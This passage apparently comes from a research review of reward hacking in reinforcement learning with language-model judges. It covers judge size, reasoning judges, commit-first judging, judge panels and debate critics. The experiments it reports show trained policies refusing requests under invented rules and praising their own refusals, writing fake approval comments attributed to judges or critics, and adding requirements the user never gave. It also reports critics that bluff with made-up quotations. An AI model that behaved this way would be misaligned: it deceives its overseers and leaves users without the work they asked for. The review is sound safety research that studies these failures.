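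This is poor support for the gap account, but it doesn't fully fit the judge account either. All four judges were less accurate on the larger policy's answers, which should have made the judges easier for that policy to exploit. Perhaps a policy that already solves most problems gives the judge more good answers to reward.

The experiment provides very little evidence about judges weaker than the policy, which are the subject of the gap account's main prediction. The only smaller judge, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, solved nearly as many problems as the policy, and its AUC was slightly higher than that of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge on the same policy. Exploitation followed a similar course with both judges, but it could hardly have been worse with the smaller one because both were already accepting almost every wrong answer. Wang had first tried a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5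 model, which would have been a clearer test, but its AUC of 0.58 was below the minimum of 0.60 for inclusion.

An effect that appears only once the policy is well ahead would therefore have gone unnoticed. There is some precedent for such an effect in 2022 work by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, which Wang cites. They found that more capable agents can exploit badly specified rewards more, sometimes with a sudden jump as capability grows. The judges also answered without reasoning first, and Liu and colleagues found such judges easy to exploit in tasks without an answer key. A judge that can solve a problem step by step may not use that ability when it has to answer at once.

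### Larger judges in other settings

A larger judge usually helped in other experiments too, but by varying amounts. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2025) varied the sizes of both the judge and the policy between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters on creative writing. Their judges were generative reward models, which judge by producing text. According to Wang, they found that the size of the reward model mattered most, even when it was already far larger than the policy. If so, a judge is worth improving even after it matches the policy.

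The largest gains come from image generation. Wu, Gao and colleagues (*RewardDance*, 2025) trained reward models of 1 to 26 billion parameters to judge whether one image was better than another for the same prompt. They then used each to train image generators, and people checked whether the resulting images matched their prompts. ByteDance's Seedream 3.0 scored 74.1 out of 100 before this training, 74.9 after training with the smallest reward model and 84.8 with the largest. For FLUX.1-dev, an open model, the smallest reward model raised the score from 67.0 to 70.7 and the largest to 73.6.

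A judge's accuracy on familiar data didn't always predict how useful it would be. The reward model with 4 billion parameters was less accurate than the one with 2 billion on comparisons similar to its training data, but training Seedream with it gave much better results. Accuracy on unfamiliar comparisons rose with size, from 69% to 81%, and Wu and colleagues consider this accuracy the better predictor of usefulness. Their view is plausible for any judge under optimization, since training moves the policy toward outputs the judge hasn't seen.

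They also trained a version of Seedream with a fifth as many parameters. Replacing the 8-billion-parameter reward model with the largest one raised the full model's score by 3.2 points and the smaller model's by 1.8. They conclude that larger generators need correspondingly larger reward models to reach their full potential. This result supports improving the judge along with the policy, although a larger generator might make better use of good feedback without being more likely to exploit a weak judge.

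Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, found much smaller benefits for language models. They trained a 9-billion-parameter policy with either an equal-sized reward model or a 32-billion-parameter one. The policy's average score on five tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding was 50.7 before training, 52.3 after training with the equal-sized reward model and 53.5 with the larger one. When the policy wrote 16 answers per question during training instead of 4, the larger reward model's advantage shrank to 0.6 points.

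On AlignBench, which tests how well answers match human preferences, the smaller reward model did clearly better. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger one may have learned the noise in people's preferences. If they're right, a larger value judge could be worse when it is trained on inconsistent human opinions, even though a larger judge helps with mathematics.

Larger policies also benefited less from a fixed reward model. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% to 1.9% as the policy grew from 9 to 200 billion parameters. On the gap account, this could be because the judge was less capable than the larger policies. But larger policies also start with higher scores and have less room to improve. In the 2022 experiments with gold judges, the larger policy also gained less, even though it didn't exploit the reward model more.

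Changing the training method can help as much as using a larger judge. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that exploits often sit on narrow peaks, where a small change to the policy would sharply lower its score. Their method penalizes steep gradients during training, which steers the policy toward broader peaks. A 0.5-billion-parameter policy trained this way with a small judge did as well on grade-school mathematics as one trained without the penalty under a larger judge. The judges ranged from 1.5 to 4 billion parameters. Training took 84 minutes with the penalty and the smallest judge, and 88 minutes with the largest judge and no penalty.

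In the same experiments, one policy and its judge each had 1.5 billion parameters. The judge saw the correct answer to every problem, yet without any penalty the policy's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. With the gradient penalty, accuracy rose to 67.8%, close to the 72.9% the policy reached without the penalty when a simple rule checked its answers. Under the same judge and with no penalty, the smaller policy improved from 3% to about 21%. The gap account would predict this difference, but the smaller policy's accuracy started too low to fall much, and the larger policy's result seems to come from a single run. In some of the exploits Ackermann and colleagues saw, the policy filled its answers with extra brackets and made-up formatting tags.

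### What each experiment counted as exploitation

These studies also measured different things, which explains part of the disagreement.

| Study | Stand-in for the true standard | What counted as exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | A gold judge | The reward model's score outruns the gold score |
| Engels and colleagues | The outcome of a game | None; the overseer only wins or loses |
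| Wang | An answer key | The judge accepts a growing share of wrong answers |
| Wu and colleagues | Human ratings of images | Scores vary little late in training |
| Hou and colleagues | Benchmark results | Not measured directly |
| Ackermann and colleagues | An answer key | The judge's score rises while accuracy falls |

Of these experiments, *RewardDance* measures exploitation least directly, if exploitation means a mismatch between score and true worth. Wu and colleagues treat varied scores late in training as proof that their largest reward models resist exploitation, because a policy that has found a trick tends to produce the same kind of image every time. But scores could also vary because the policy was misleading the judge in many different ways, and uniform scores could mean that all the images were good. Human ratings improved with reward models of every size, so the experiment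 never reached the point where further optimization made the images worse.

Improved results also don't show that a judge has fewer blind spots. A larger judge may raise the policy's benchmark scores by ranking ordinary outputs better, even if the policy is also learning to exploit the judge. In the experiments by Hou and colleagues, the reward model's scores kept rising after results on most reasoning tests had leveled off. Exploitation would produce that pattern, but so would harmless changes in style that the reward model scored higher.

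Counting accepted wrong answers has the opposite weakness, because it ignores how many right answers the policy gives. Under the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the smaller policy's accuracy on held-out problems was 33% both before training and at step 150, while the judge became almost three times as likely to accept a wrong answer. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that training had done neither good nor harm.

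None of these standards is close to approval after full reflection. A larger judge helped a great deal in *RewardDance*, where the human raters only had to check whether an image contained what the prompt described. The smaller judge did better on AlignBench, which covers broader preferences.

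## Experiments that change how the judge reasons

The judges in Wang's crossed study gave each verdict without reasoning first. A judge of the same size might resist exploitation better if it thought through each output before scoring it, or if it worked out its own answer and compared the policy's answer with that, and recent experiments have tried both approaches.

### Small judges trained to imitate a large one

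Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied requests that have no answer key, such as essays and advice. Their gold judge, OpenAI's open reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict those scores. Some of these judges learned to give a score directly. Others learned to reason first, by imitating the gold judge's written reasoning (distillation) and then through reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the gold judge's. The researchers then trained policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. During this training, the gold judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new requests.

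The policies exploited every judge that scored without reasoning. Most policies eventually got the top score of 9 from the judge they trained against, while their scores from the gold judge peaked and then fell. A larger judge delayed the fall and raised the peak, much as larger reward models did for Gao and colleagues, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent the fall. A KL penalty during training against that judge didn't prevent it either, at any of the four strengths tested.

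With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold judge's scores kept rising until the end of training. A small judge that reasoned therefore seemed to succeed where a judge more than three times its size had failed. With a reasoning judge of 1.7 billion parameters, the gold score peaked higher than with a non-reasoning judge of that size, but then declined.

The table shows how well several of the judges agreed with the gold judge on ordinary answers, and how the policies trained against those judges fared. An agreement score of 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

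| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Peak, then fall |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Peak, then fall |
| 4B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.1 | Stay low |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | Stay low |
| 8B, short reasoning | 79.9 | Severe exploitation |
| 8B, medium reasoning | 86.0 | Better, but below long reasoning |
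| 4B, long reasoning | 85.9 | Keep rising |
| 8B, long reasoning | 89.3 | Keep rising |

Agreement on ordinary answers poorly predicted what happened in training. The judge given rubrics, which were lists of criteria the gold judge wrote for each request, had the highest agreement of all, but the policy still exploited it. The two 4-billion-parameter judges had almost equal agreement, but only the one that had imitated the gold judge's reasoning led to high gold scores. The length of the reasoning also mattered. The short, medium and long versions averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens (words or pieces of words).

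*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that letting the judge reason during training helped one judge model and hurt another.

### What the policy had learned

Liu and colleagues then inspected more than 100 outputs from one of the successful policies, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. By step 1,100, the model was refusing requests, making up a rule that forbade exactly what the user had asked for, and adding an assessment that praised the refusal as correct. All the inspected outputs followed this pattern. The gold judge treated the invented rule as real and gave such a refusal full marks.

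The gold judge already had instructions to look for outputs crafted to get a high score. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times to target this specific strategy, but the gold judge still didn't catch it.

The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in the experiment. The test used Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed competitor. The Llama policy won about 90% of its comparisons in creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 and close to OpenAI's o3, both far more capable models. It won 39% on the benchmark's harder technical questions.

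A second Llama policy, trained against a judge that compared two answers at a time, reached a win rate of 91% in creative writing and 86% on the technical questions. The policy added requirements to the user's request that were worded so that only its own answer met them, and GPT-4.1 tended to mistake them for the user's. Policies that started from Qwen models didn't do as well on the benchmark, so whether a policy finds such a strategy may depend on the starting model's initial behavior.

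These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a judge is safe as long as it is more capable than the policy. The policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, found its strategy by training against a small judge. It never trained against gpt-oss-120b or GPT-4.1, but both had the same weakness despite being much more capable than the policy.

### When the true standard is another model

If the researchers had looked only at the scores, they would have concluded that reasoning judges prevent exploitation. To see why a gold judge can mislead in this way, split the error of the training judge into a part S that the gold judge shares and a part X that it doesn't. With V as an answer's true value,

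training judge's score = V + S + X

gold judge's score = V + S.

The difference between the two scores is X, so this kind of experiment detects only errors that the judges don't share. Suppose an honest essay is worth 6 and both judges score it 6, while a refusal is worth 1 but both judges score it 9. If a policy switches from essays to refusals, both scores rise by 3 and the true value falls by 5, but the measured exploitation is zero.

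Distillation may have made this worse. A judge that learns to reason like the gold judge probably inherits some of its blind spots, so a policy that exploits one also exploits the other. This could explain why gold scores rose so much only when the judge had imitated long reasoning, but a judge that reasons at length may also be better at recognizing good answers. Gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and quickly after that. Some of the early rise may have been real improvement.

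Other evidence suggests that gpt-oss-120b makes many mistakes even without such extreme outputs. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* also used it as a training judge. A panel of three frontier models unanimously rejected 15% to 21% of the criteria that gpt-oss-120b newly credited in medicine, and 19% to 28% in science. The paper treats the panel as a stronger reference but not as the truth, which seems right because the panel's members may share errors too.

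A falling gold score is more informative than a rising one, though it isn't conclusive. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on science questions and saw the gold score fall more than 20 points from its peak while the training judge's score stayed high. They note that a constant bias in the gold judge couldn't cause this drop, but that its errors might change as the policy's style changes. They therefore checked which criteria the training judge had wrongly credited.

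The same caution applies to Gao and colleagues' fitted curves. When their gold score fell, the policy was exploiting errors that the gold judge didn't share. While the gold score rose, true quality may have been rising more slowly, or not at all. The exploitation in Liu and colleagues' experiment was obvious to anyone who read a few outputs, but a hospital plan that misled both judges about its effects on patients would be much harder to spot.

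### A model that approves its own mistakes

Zhou avoided this problem by checking answers against an answer key. The 4-billion-parameter model that trained on its own verdicts came to accept 94% of its answers, but it was still right only about 20% of the time.

How much the judge overstates accuracy depends on three numbers. Let a be the share of answers that are correct, FPR the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts (its false-positive rate), and FNR the share of correct answers that it rejects (its false-negative rate). The judge accepts a share 1 − FNR of the correct answers and a share FPR of the wrong ones, so

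pass rate = a(1 − FNR) + (1 − a)FPR.

Subtracting a gives the gap between the pass rate and the truth:

gap = (1 − a) × FPR − a × FNR.

In one of Zhou's three runs, the judge's false positive rate (FPR) rose from about 0.65 before training to 0.91 afterward, while its false negative rate (FNR) stayed near 0.04. The gap, (1 − a) × FPR − a × FNR, was 0.79 × 0.65 − 0.21 × 0.04, or about 0.51, before training and 0.80 × 0.91 − 0.20 × 0.04, or about 0.72, afterward. Almost all of the increase came from the judge accepting more wrong answers.

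Since FPR can't exceed 1, the gap can't exceed 1 − a, so a judge can't overrate a policy by much if the policy is usually right. When Zhou let the same model reason before answering, on a related set of problems, its accuracy was 84% and the gap after training was only 0.09, but the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers. A small gap can therefore reflect a good policy rather than a robust judge. The maximum gap grows if training makes the policy less accurate, as it did with some of Wang's judges.

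The wrong answers the judge accepted were cleanly laid out and shorter on average than before training, and they contained arithmetic errors rather than obvious tricks. With Gemma, a 12-billion-parameter model from another family, the judge's pass rate rose in three of five runs and stayed roughly level in the other two, so training this short doesn't always lead to exploitation.

### Larger judges and panels

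Zhou asked other models, which had taken no part in the training, to judge the 4-billion-parameter model's answers. A 14-billion-parameter judge from the same family accepted 57% of the wrong answers the model wrote before training and 77% of those it wrote afterward. The acceptance rate rose from 48% to 57% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge and from 76% to 92% for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma judge.

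Zhou combined judges from the three families and accepted an answer only if all of them did. This panel still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in that run, and 65% on average over three runs.

Zhou's explanation is that all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. Let s stand for that plausibility, and let qᵢ(s) be the chance that judge i accepts a wrong answer with plausibility s. If the judges' verdicts are otherwise independent and each qᵢ rises with s, then

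panel's FPR = average of q₁(s)q₂(s)q₃(s) ≥ FPR₁ × FPR₂ × FPR₃.

Suppose half of a policy's wrong answers look plausible, and each of three judges accepts 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Each judge then accepts half of all wrong answers. If their errors were independent, a panel that requires all three to accept would pass 12.5% of wrong answers. It instead passes 36.5%, because the judges tend to be wrong about the same answers. If training makes every wrong answer look plausible, the figure rises to 73%. Replacing unanimity with a majority vote, or with any other rule under which an extra acceptance never counts against an answer, doesn't remove the problem.

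In Zhou's data, the panel accepted 55% of the wrong answers, and it would have accepted 47% if the judges' errors had been independent. So most of the panel's failure comes from each judge accepting so many wrong answers by itself, and shared errors account for the rest. Training directly against the panel raised the share of wrong answers it accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a 14-billion-parameter judge outside the panel also rose, from 56% to 85%.

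The argument doesn't cover a judge that responds to something other than plausibility, such as the result of running a program. It also doesn't apply to debate, where another model argues against the answer.

Judges' errors also overlap outside mathematics. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 medical judgments that one judge got wrong. Three language-model judges gave the same wrong verdict 56% of the time, whereas independent errors would have produced about 28%.

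### Making the judge answer first

The judge in Zhou's main experiment could solve 93% of the problems when it worked on them itself. The policy was the same model but had to answer without reasoning, so it solved only about 20%. The judge still accepted about nine in ten of the policy's wrong answers, because it didn't use its ability to solve the problems when judging.

When told to solve the problem before scoring, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required it to write its own final answer before making any comparison, and to accept the policy's answer only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the policy's answer throughout. Hiding the policy's answer until the judge had finished worked equally well.

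The reason this works can be put as a bound. Suppose the judge's answer doesn't depend on the policy's. The judge can accept a wrong answer only if it has produced the same wrong answer itself, so

FPR ≤ 1 − (the judge's accuracy on the problems the policy gets wrong).

A judge that solves 93% of those problems can accept at most 7% of the wrong answers. The measured 1.2% is lower because two solvers that are both wrong usually make different mistakes. The 71.9% is far above 7%, which implies that the judge's supposedly independent solution was influenced by the answer it was shown.

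Even if the policy learns to predict the judge's mistakes, the gap between its pass rate and its accuracy can't exceed the judge's overall error rate, because the judge must be wrong to accept a wrong answer. A policy that always gave the same answers as a 93% accurate judge would reach this limit, with a pass rate of 100% and an accuracy of 93%.

This guarantee depends only on the judge's accuracy. If the judge and the policy both solve 20% of the problems, the gap can be as large as 0.80, but if both solve 95%, it can't exceed 0.05. Matching the judge to the policy therefore protects against exploitation only to the extent that it makes the judge accurate.

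Zhou also used the independent answers as the training reward. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers in the test sample. The new reward prevented the false improvement, but the policy's accuracy hardly changed.

Part of the benefit may come from letting the judge reason at greater length. Zhou limited the ordinary judge's replies to 256 tokens, while in the experiments with Gemma, the model that solved the problems independently could reason and use 2,048. Telling the judge to solve the problem first may also fail if the judge reproduces the answer it is evaluating. For the technical questions on Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 had instructions to write its own answer before judging. In an example from Liu and colleagues, it reproduced the policy's program as its own answer, including the invented requirements, and then declared that the policy's answer matched.

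### When the judge's own answer is wrong

Committing to a solution first helps only a judge that can solve the task. Zhou tested this on programming problems by choosing among 16 programs from a 1.7-billion-parameter model. When a judge of the same size committed first, the gap between its pass rate and the true pass rate grew from 0.59 to 0.64. For an 8-billion-parameter judge, it reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23, and a 14-billion-parameter judge did no better than that.

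In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) tested the method on small programming tasks. One model wrote programs in rounds, and each new round started from the two highest-scoring programs. Half of each score came from tests available to the search and half from the judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Gozel counted the programs that scored high but failed hidden tests.

On a task about merging overlapping intervals, 90 of 96 programs fell into this category in one run and 93 of 96 in another. The judge had found the faulty line and cited it as a strength. When the judge committed to its own program first, the number dropped to zero in both runs. On a task about reading durations such as "2h30m", the same method raised the count from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The judge's own program was wrong on this task, and in one run the search ended with programs that did exactly as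 well on the hidden tests as the judge's.

The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was much harder to exploit on the interval task, giving only 4 of 96 programs an undeserved high score. It solved the task in all three attempts, while Opus solved it in only one of three. Opus could therefore easily have committed to a wrong program, so the method's success on this task may have been partly luck. Gozel used only four tasks, two of which were too easy to reveal anything, and ran the smaller judge only once. Still, the results fit the bound, which depends on the judge's skill at the task, not its size.

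Lin and colleagues found the same pattern without any optimization. Judges that used their own answers as a reference became more accurate on questions they had answered correctly and less accurate on the others.

The need for independent answers also complicates the plan to keep improving the judge along with the policy. The simplest way to match the two is to use the newest version of the policy as the judge, but then their mistakes change together. In a related method, a model trains to agree with the most common answer among its own attempts. When that answer is wrong, each update makes it more common still, as *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that training was much more stable when the answers used for training came from a fixed earlier version of the model. But a judge that developers freeze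 could fall behind the policy.

### What could replace the answer in a value judgment

Zhou's method needs a final answer that a program can compare exactly, such as the number that all correct solutions to a math problem end in. Two good hospital plans may have almost nothing in common, so a judge that wrote its own plan and accepted only matching ones would reject nearly every good plan. Gozel left subjective tasks out of the study because it is unclear what it would mean to commit to an answer on them.

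A looser version would have the judge write its own plan and use it as a guide, but the evidence for this is weak. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 judges on five sets of human preferences between answers. Average accuracy was 72.3% with a basic prompt, 73.3% when the judge first wrote its own answer, and 79.1% when it had answers from a stronger model and detailed instructions on how to use them. For open-ended tasks, a reference therefore seems to help mainly by adding knowledge the judge lacks.

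A reference can also do harm when many answers are acceptable. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, asked judges to find errors in news summaries. Showing a judge the original article made its complaints more precise, but adding a correct summary by someone else undid 82% of that gain. On questions with a single right answer, a reference helped. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges often disregard a reference that conflicts with what they believe.

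The judge could instead commit to a list of criteria before it sees any plan, which Zhou suggests as future work. This would stop a persuasive plan from changing the criteria, but it wouldn't stop the policy from exploiting how the judge applies them, as happened with Liu and colleagues' rubrics. It also wouldn't protect anything the list leaves out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, strong judges with a rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while strong judges without one preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant.

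A fixed list also gives the policy a stable target, so Yang and colleagues ignored a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. On science questions, this raised the gold judge's average score late in training by 6 to 7 points for their largest policy. The score still fell by at least 16 points from its peak, compared with about 21 without the change.

Another possibility is to split the value judgment into narrower questions whose answers can be compared. Before reading the city's plan in full, the judge could use a neutral summary to estimate how many patients would leave the waiting list without treatment, or whether the sickest would wait longer, and then compare its answers with the plan's claims. This would expose a plan that shortens the list by discouraging patients, provided the summary mentioned what discourages them and someone had thought to ask about patients leaving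 untreated.

Yes-or-no questions would provide less protection than math problems do, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, while two wrong numbers rarely do. A judge that answers 80% of such yes-or-no questions correctly, whatever the policy claims, would accept 20% of the false claims, and a policy could learn which ones. Estimates of quantities would be better, although the judge would then have to decide how close two estimates must be to count as a match.

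The judge could also commit to an overall verdict on the summary before it reads the policy's arguments. Early verdicts seem to persist. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examined how a score from an earlier evaluation affects a judge's own score. In the case where it tested remedies, neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced the effect. The judge's own early verdict might similarly help it resist later persuasion, but it would also make the judge resist good arguments, which approval after full reflection is supposed to take into account.

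The early verdict might not be well considered either. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) examined the written reasoning of three models on moral questions. The models often took a side within the first third of their analysis, and their later checks were often superficial. Committing first works in mathematics because the judge's own answer is usually right, and researchers can measure how often. Nobody has a comparable figure for how often a model correctly predicts what people would approve of on reflection, so the bound exists for a value judge, but its size is unknown.

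## Experiments that add a critic to help the judge

If the policy becomes more capable than the judge, a critic as capable as the policy might help the judge evaluate it. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, the critic is a second copy of the policy, rewarded for persuading the judge that the first copy's output is bad. As the policy improves, the critic gets better at finding flaws, even if nobody upgrades the judge. The judge still has to decide whether an alleged flaw is real, but that should be easier than finding it. Informed oversight is hard because the judge lacks information, and a critic could also supply some of it.

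Early attempts to train debaters did not make judges noticeably more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first success, on reading-comprehension questions where debaters had to defend assigned answers. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate also stops a policy from learning to exploit the judge.

### How the game works

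One model plays both solver and critic. As solver, it reads a competition-style mathematics problem, reasons in private and writes a solution. As critic, it sees the problem and the solution, but not the private reasoning, and writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. In some runs, the solver then writes a rebuttal. A weaker judge reads the exchange and votes eight times on whether the solver's original answer is correct.

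The solver's reward is its share of the votes, and the critic's reward is the remaining share. If the solver gets six of eight votes, its reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. The same model plays both roles and is trained on both, while the judge stays frozen. The answer key is used only to measure the results.

The critic's role is to improve the solver's first response. After training, developers would keep only that response from the debate, so Kenton and colleagues accept that the critic may lie. They compare it to a lawyer who argues a case as strongly as possible, whatever the truth.

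They measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 when the judge's verdicts always match the answer key and 0 when the two are unrelated. Let TP and FP be the numbers of correct and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and FN and TN the numbers of correct and wrong answers that it rejects. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

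Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 6 of the 30 wrong ones. The judge's MCC is 0.69. If it later accepts 67 correct solutions and 24 wrong ones, the solver's average reward rises from 0.69 to 0.91, but the MCC falls to 0.25.

### Training with and without a critic

Without a critic, reward generally kept rising while the judge's MCC fell, and accuracy peaked early and then declined. The policy also began adding comments written as if by the judge or an opponent. These comments appeared in about 90% of its outputs by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%.

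In one problem, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile during the day, in order, and the secretary always types the top one. Given that the secretary typed letter 8 before lunch, how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon? The policy answered 128 because it assumed that letter 9 would be the first one typed after lunch. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch or might type it after some of the others. The policy's solution also included statements of approval attributed to the judge and to a critic that wasn't taking part. The judge repeated the solution's argument and accepted it. During training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

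With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer. Late in training, the solver did not impersonate anyone, though it still took mathematical shortcuts. Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when training on the answer key, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the last two. The critic helped more after the peak, when accuracy held up instead of declining, so stopping at the right moment mattered less.

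Slower learning may explain some of the delay. The runs with a critic used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained the solver. But Kenton and colleagues pitted solvers against critics from slightly different points in training, and the solver seemed to stop improving about 40% of the way through and the critic at about 25%. The competition between them therefore appears to have stabilized, although new exploits could still appear in a much longer run.

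Other changes to the setup did not help. When the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one, the policy exploited it faster. Making the solver write in short numbered steps lowered accuracy. In preliminary runs, a frozen critic did no better than no critic.

Exploits also carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. When training used the answer key, rewards were much higher on training problems than on held-out ones, especially after Kenton and colleagues cut the data to a fifth. When training used the judge, the difference was much smaller. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's errors, like the tricks in *Wrong the Same Way*, recur across many problems.

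### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written verdict to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the policy exploited this judge sooner than the normal one. Adding a critic helped, and adding a rebuttal helped more, although the normal judge gained nothing from a rebuttal. With a critic and a rebuttal, the weakened judge supported nearly the same accuracy as the normal judge with a critic alone, and its MCC started lower but declined at a similar rate.

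Extra argument can make up for some of the ability a judge lacks, even when the argument is poor. Solvers used capital letters and accused the critic of misconduct in their rebuttals, but the judge still paid more attention to the mathematics than it did without a rebuttal.

In another test, the researchers instructed the solver to give convincing wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, apparently because the easiest way to win was to solve the problem. When they also told the critic to mislead the weakened judge, the critic kept inventing errors and the judge kept believing them, but the solver still reached about the same peak accuracy as in ordinary debate. Kenton and colleagues consider this a mild test, since a model that had learned to deceive might be harder to correct than one only following a prompt.

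### Critics that exploit the judge

Optimization also rewards a critic for exploiting the judge's weaknesses. In preliminary runs without word limits, critiques grew much longer, the critic won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for longer critiques, and accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think this is the default outcome of debate training with current models. Word limits prevented it, but a critic may be unable to explain a subtle flaw in only 100 words.

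Even with limits, critics learned to nitpick, for instance by objecting that a problem didn't specify real or complex numbers. In some runs, the critic was told to be honest and to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training it behaved just like a critic told to attack. Against the weakened judge, critics mainly bluffed, making up quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem.

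The normal judge could often detect a bluff by redoing the mathematics. In one debate about a geometric sequence, the critic claimed that a correct solution had mishandled the case where the first term is zero. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection.

Training a critic to persuade the judge of the truth was harder than expected. Kenton and colleagues kept the solver fixed and trained critics using the answer key. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong learned to do so reasonably well, but one rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent or too hard to change. A judge can benefit from the policy's ability through a critic only to the extent that it can follow and accept what the critic tells it.

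Critics misled the judge more severely in a concurrent experiment by another team, which Kenton and colleagues discuss. That team trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics with an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge. The critic learned to attack solutions in harsh, emotive language whether or not they were correct. When it had two turns, it learned to approve the solution in the first and attack it in the second, after the solver's last chance to reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the solver's accuracy kept rising.

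This is possible because training compares solutions to the same problem. Suppose a spurious critique lowers a correct solution's score from 0.9 to 0.3 and a wrong one's from 0.5 to 0.1. The correct solution still scores higher, so training still favors correct solutions. This training signal disappears only if the critic drives both scores to the same level.

The same team also used the policy's starting model as the judge, so the two began training with equal ability. The judge again came to reject more of the correct solutions, though more slowly and to a lesser extent. Equal starting ability therefore reduced the exploitation but didn't prevent it, at least in this single run. Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong optimization will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something else in training counteracts it. Their experiments can't confirm this for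 very capable judges, because they used only one judge model and a weakened version of it.

### When the critic knows more than the judge

Training aside, a critique is useful only if it informs the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairings of a weaker judge with a stronger model that acted as both solver and critic, using programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The critic was free to agree with the solver. They scored judges by macro-F1, which weights performance on correct and wrong answers equally.

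In three of the five pairings, debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points compared with letting the solver defend its answer unopposed. Most of the gain came from the judge rejecting more wrong answers, which lowered its false-positive rate by 7 to 10 points. The other two showed no benefit.

In all five pairings, the stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so this generator–verifier gap did not explain why debate helped in some pairings and not others. Debate helped where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's claims. The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss judge met neither condition. In the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, it had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Five pairings are too few to separate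 the effects of these two conditions from the effect of general ability.

If Elasky and colleagues are right, making the judge as capable as the policy and adding a critic are partly substitutes. A judge that already recognizes errors as well as the policy does gains little from a critic that is a copy of the policy, so a critic helps most when the judge is weaker, though not so weak that it accepts any critique.

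Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) added mathematics, bringing the count to five improvements in eight combinations of models and tasks. In one of the five, the critic only made up for the harm done by the solver's arguments. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.750 on mathematics when it just read the answer, 0.682 after hearing only the solver's full defense, and 0.746 with debate.

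The update also found that the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge did much worse when the critic was wrong. Its recall (roughly, the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Harder questions probably account for some of the drop, but the researchers think the judge was mostly accepting the critic's view without checking it. A judge that does this is only about as reliable as its critic. Each critic also came from the same model family as its judge, so the two may have shared blind spots.

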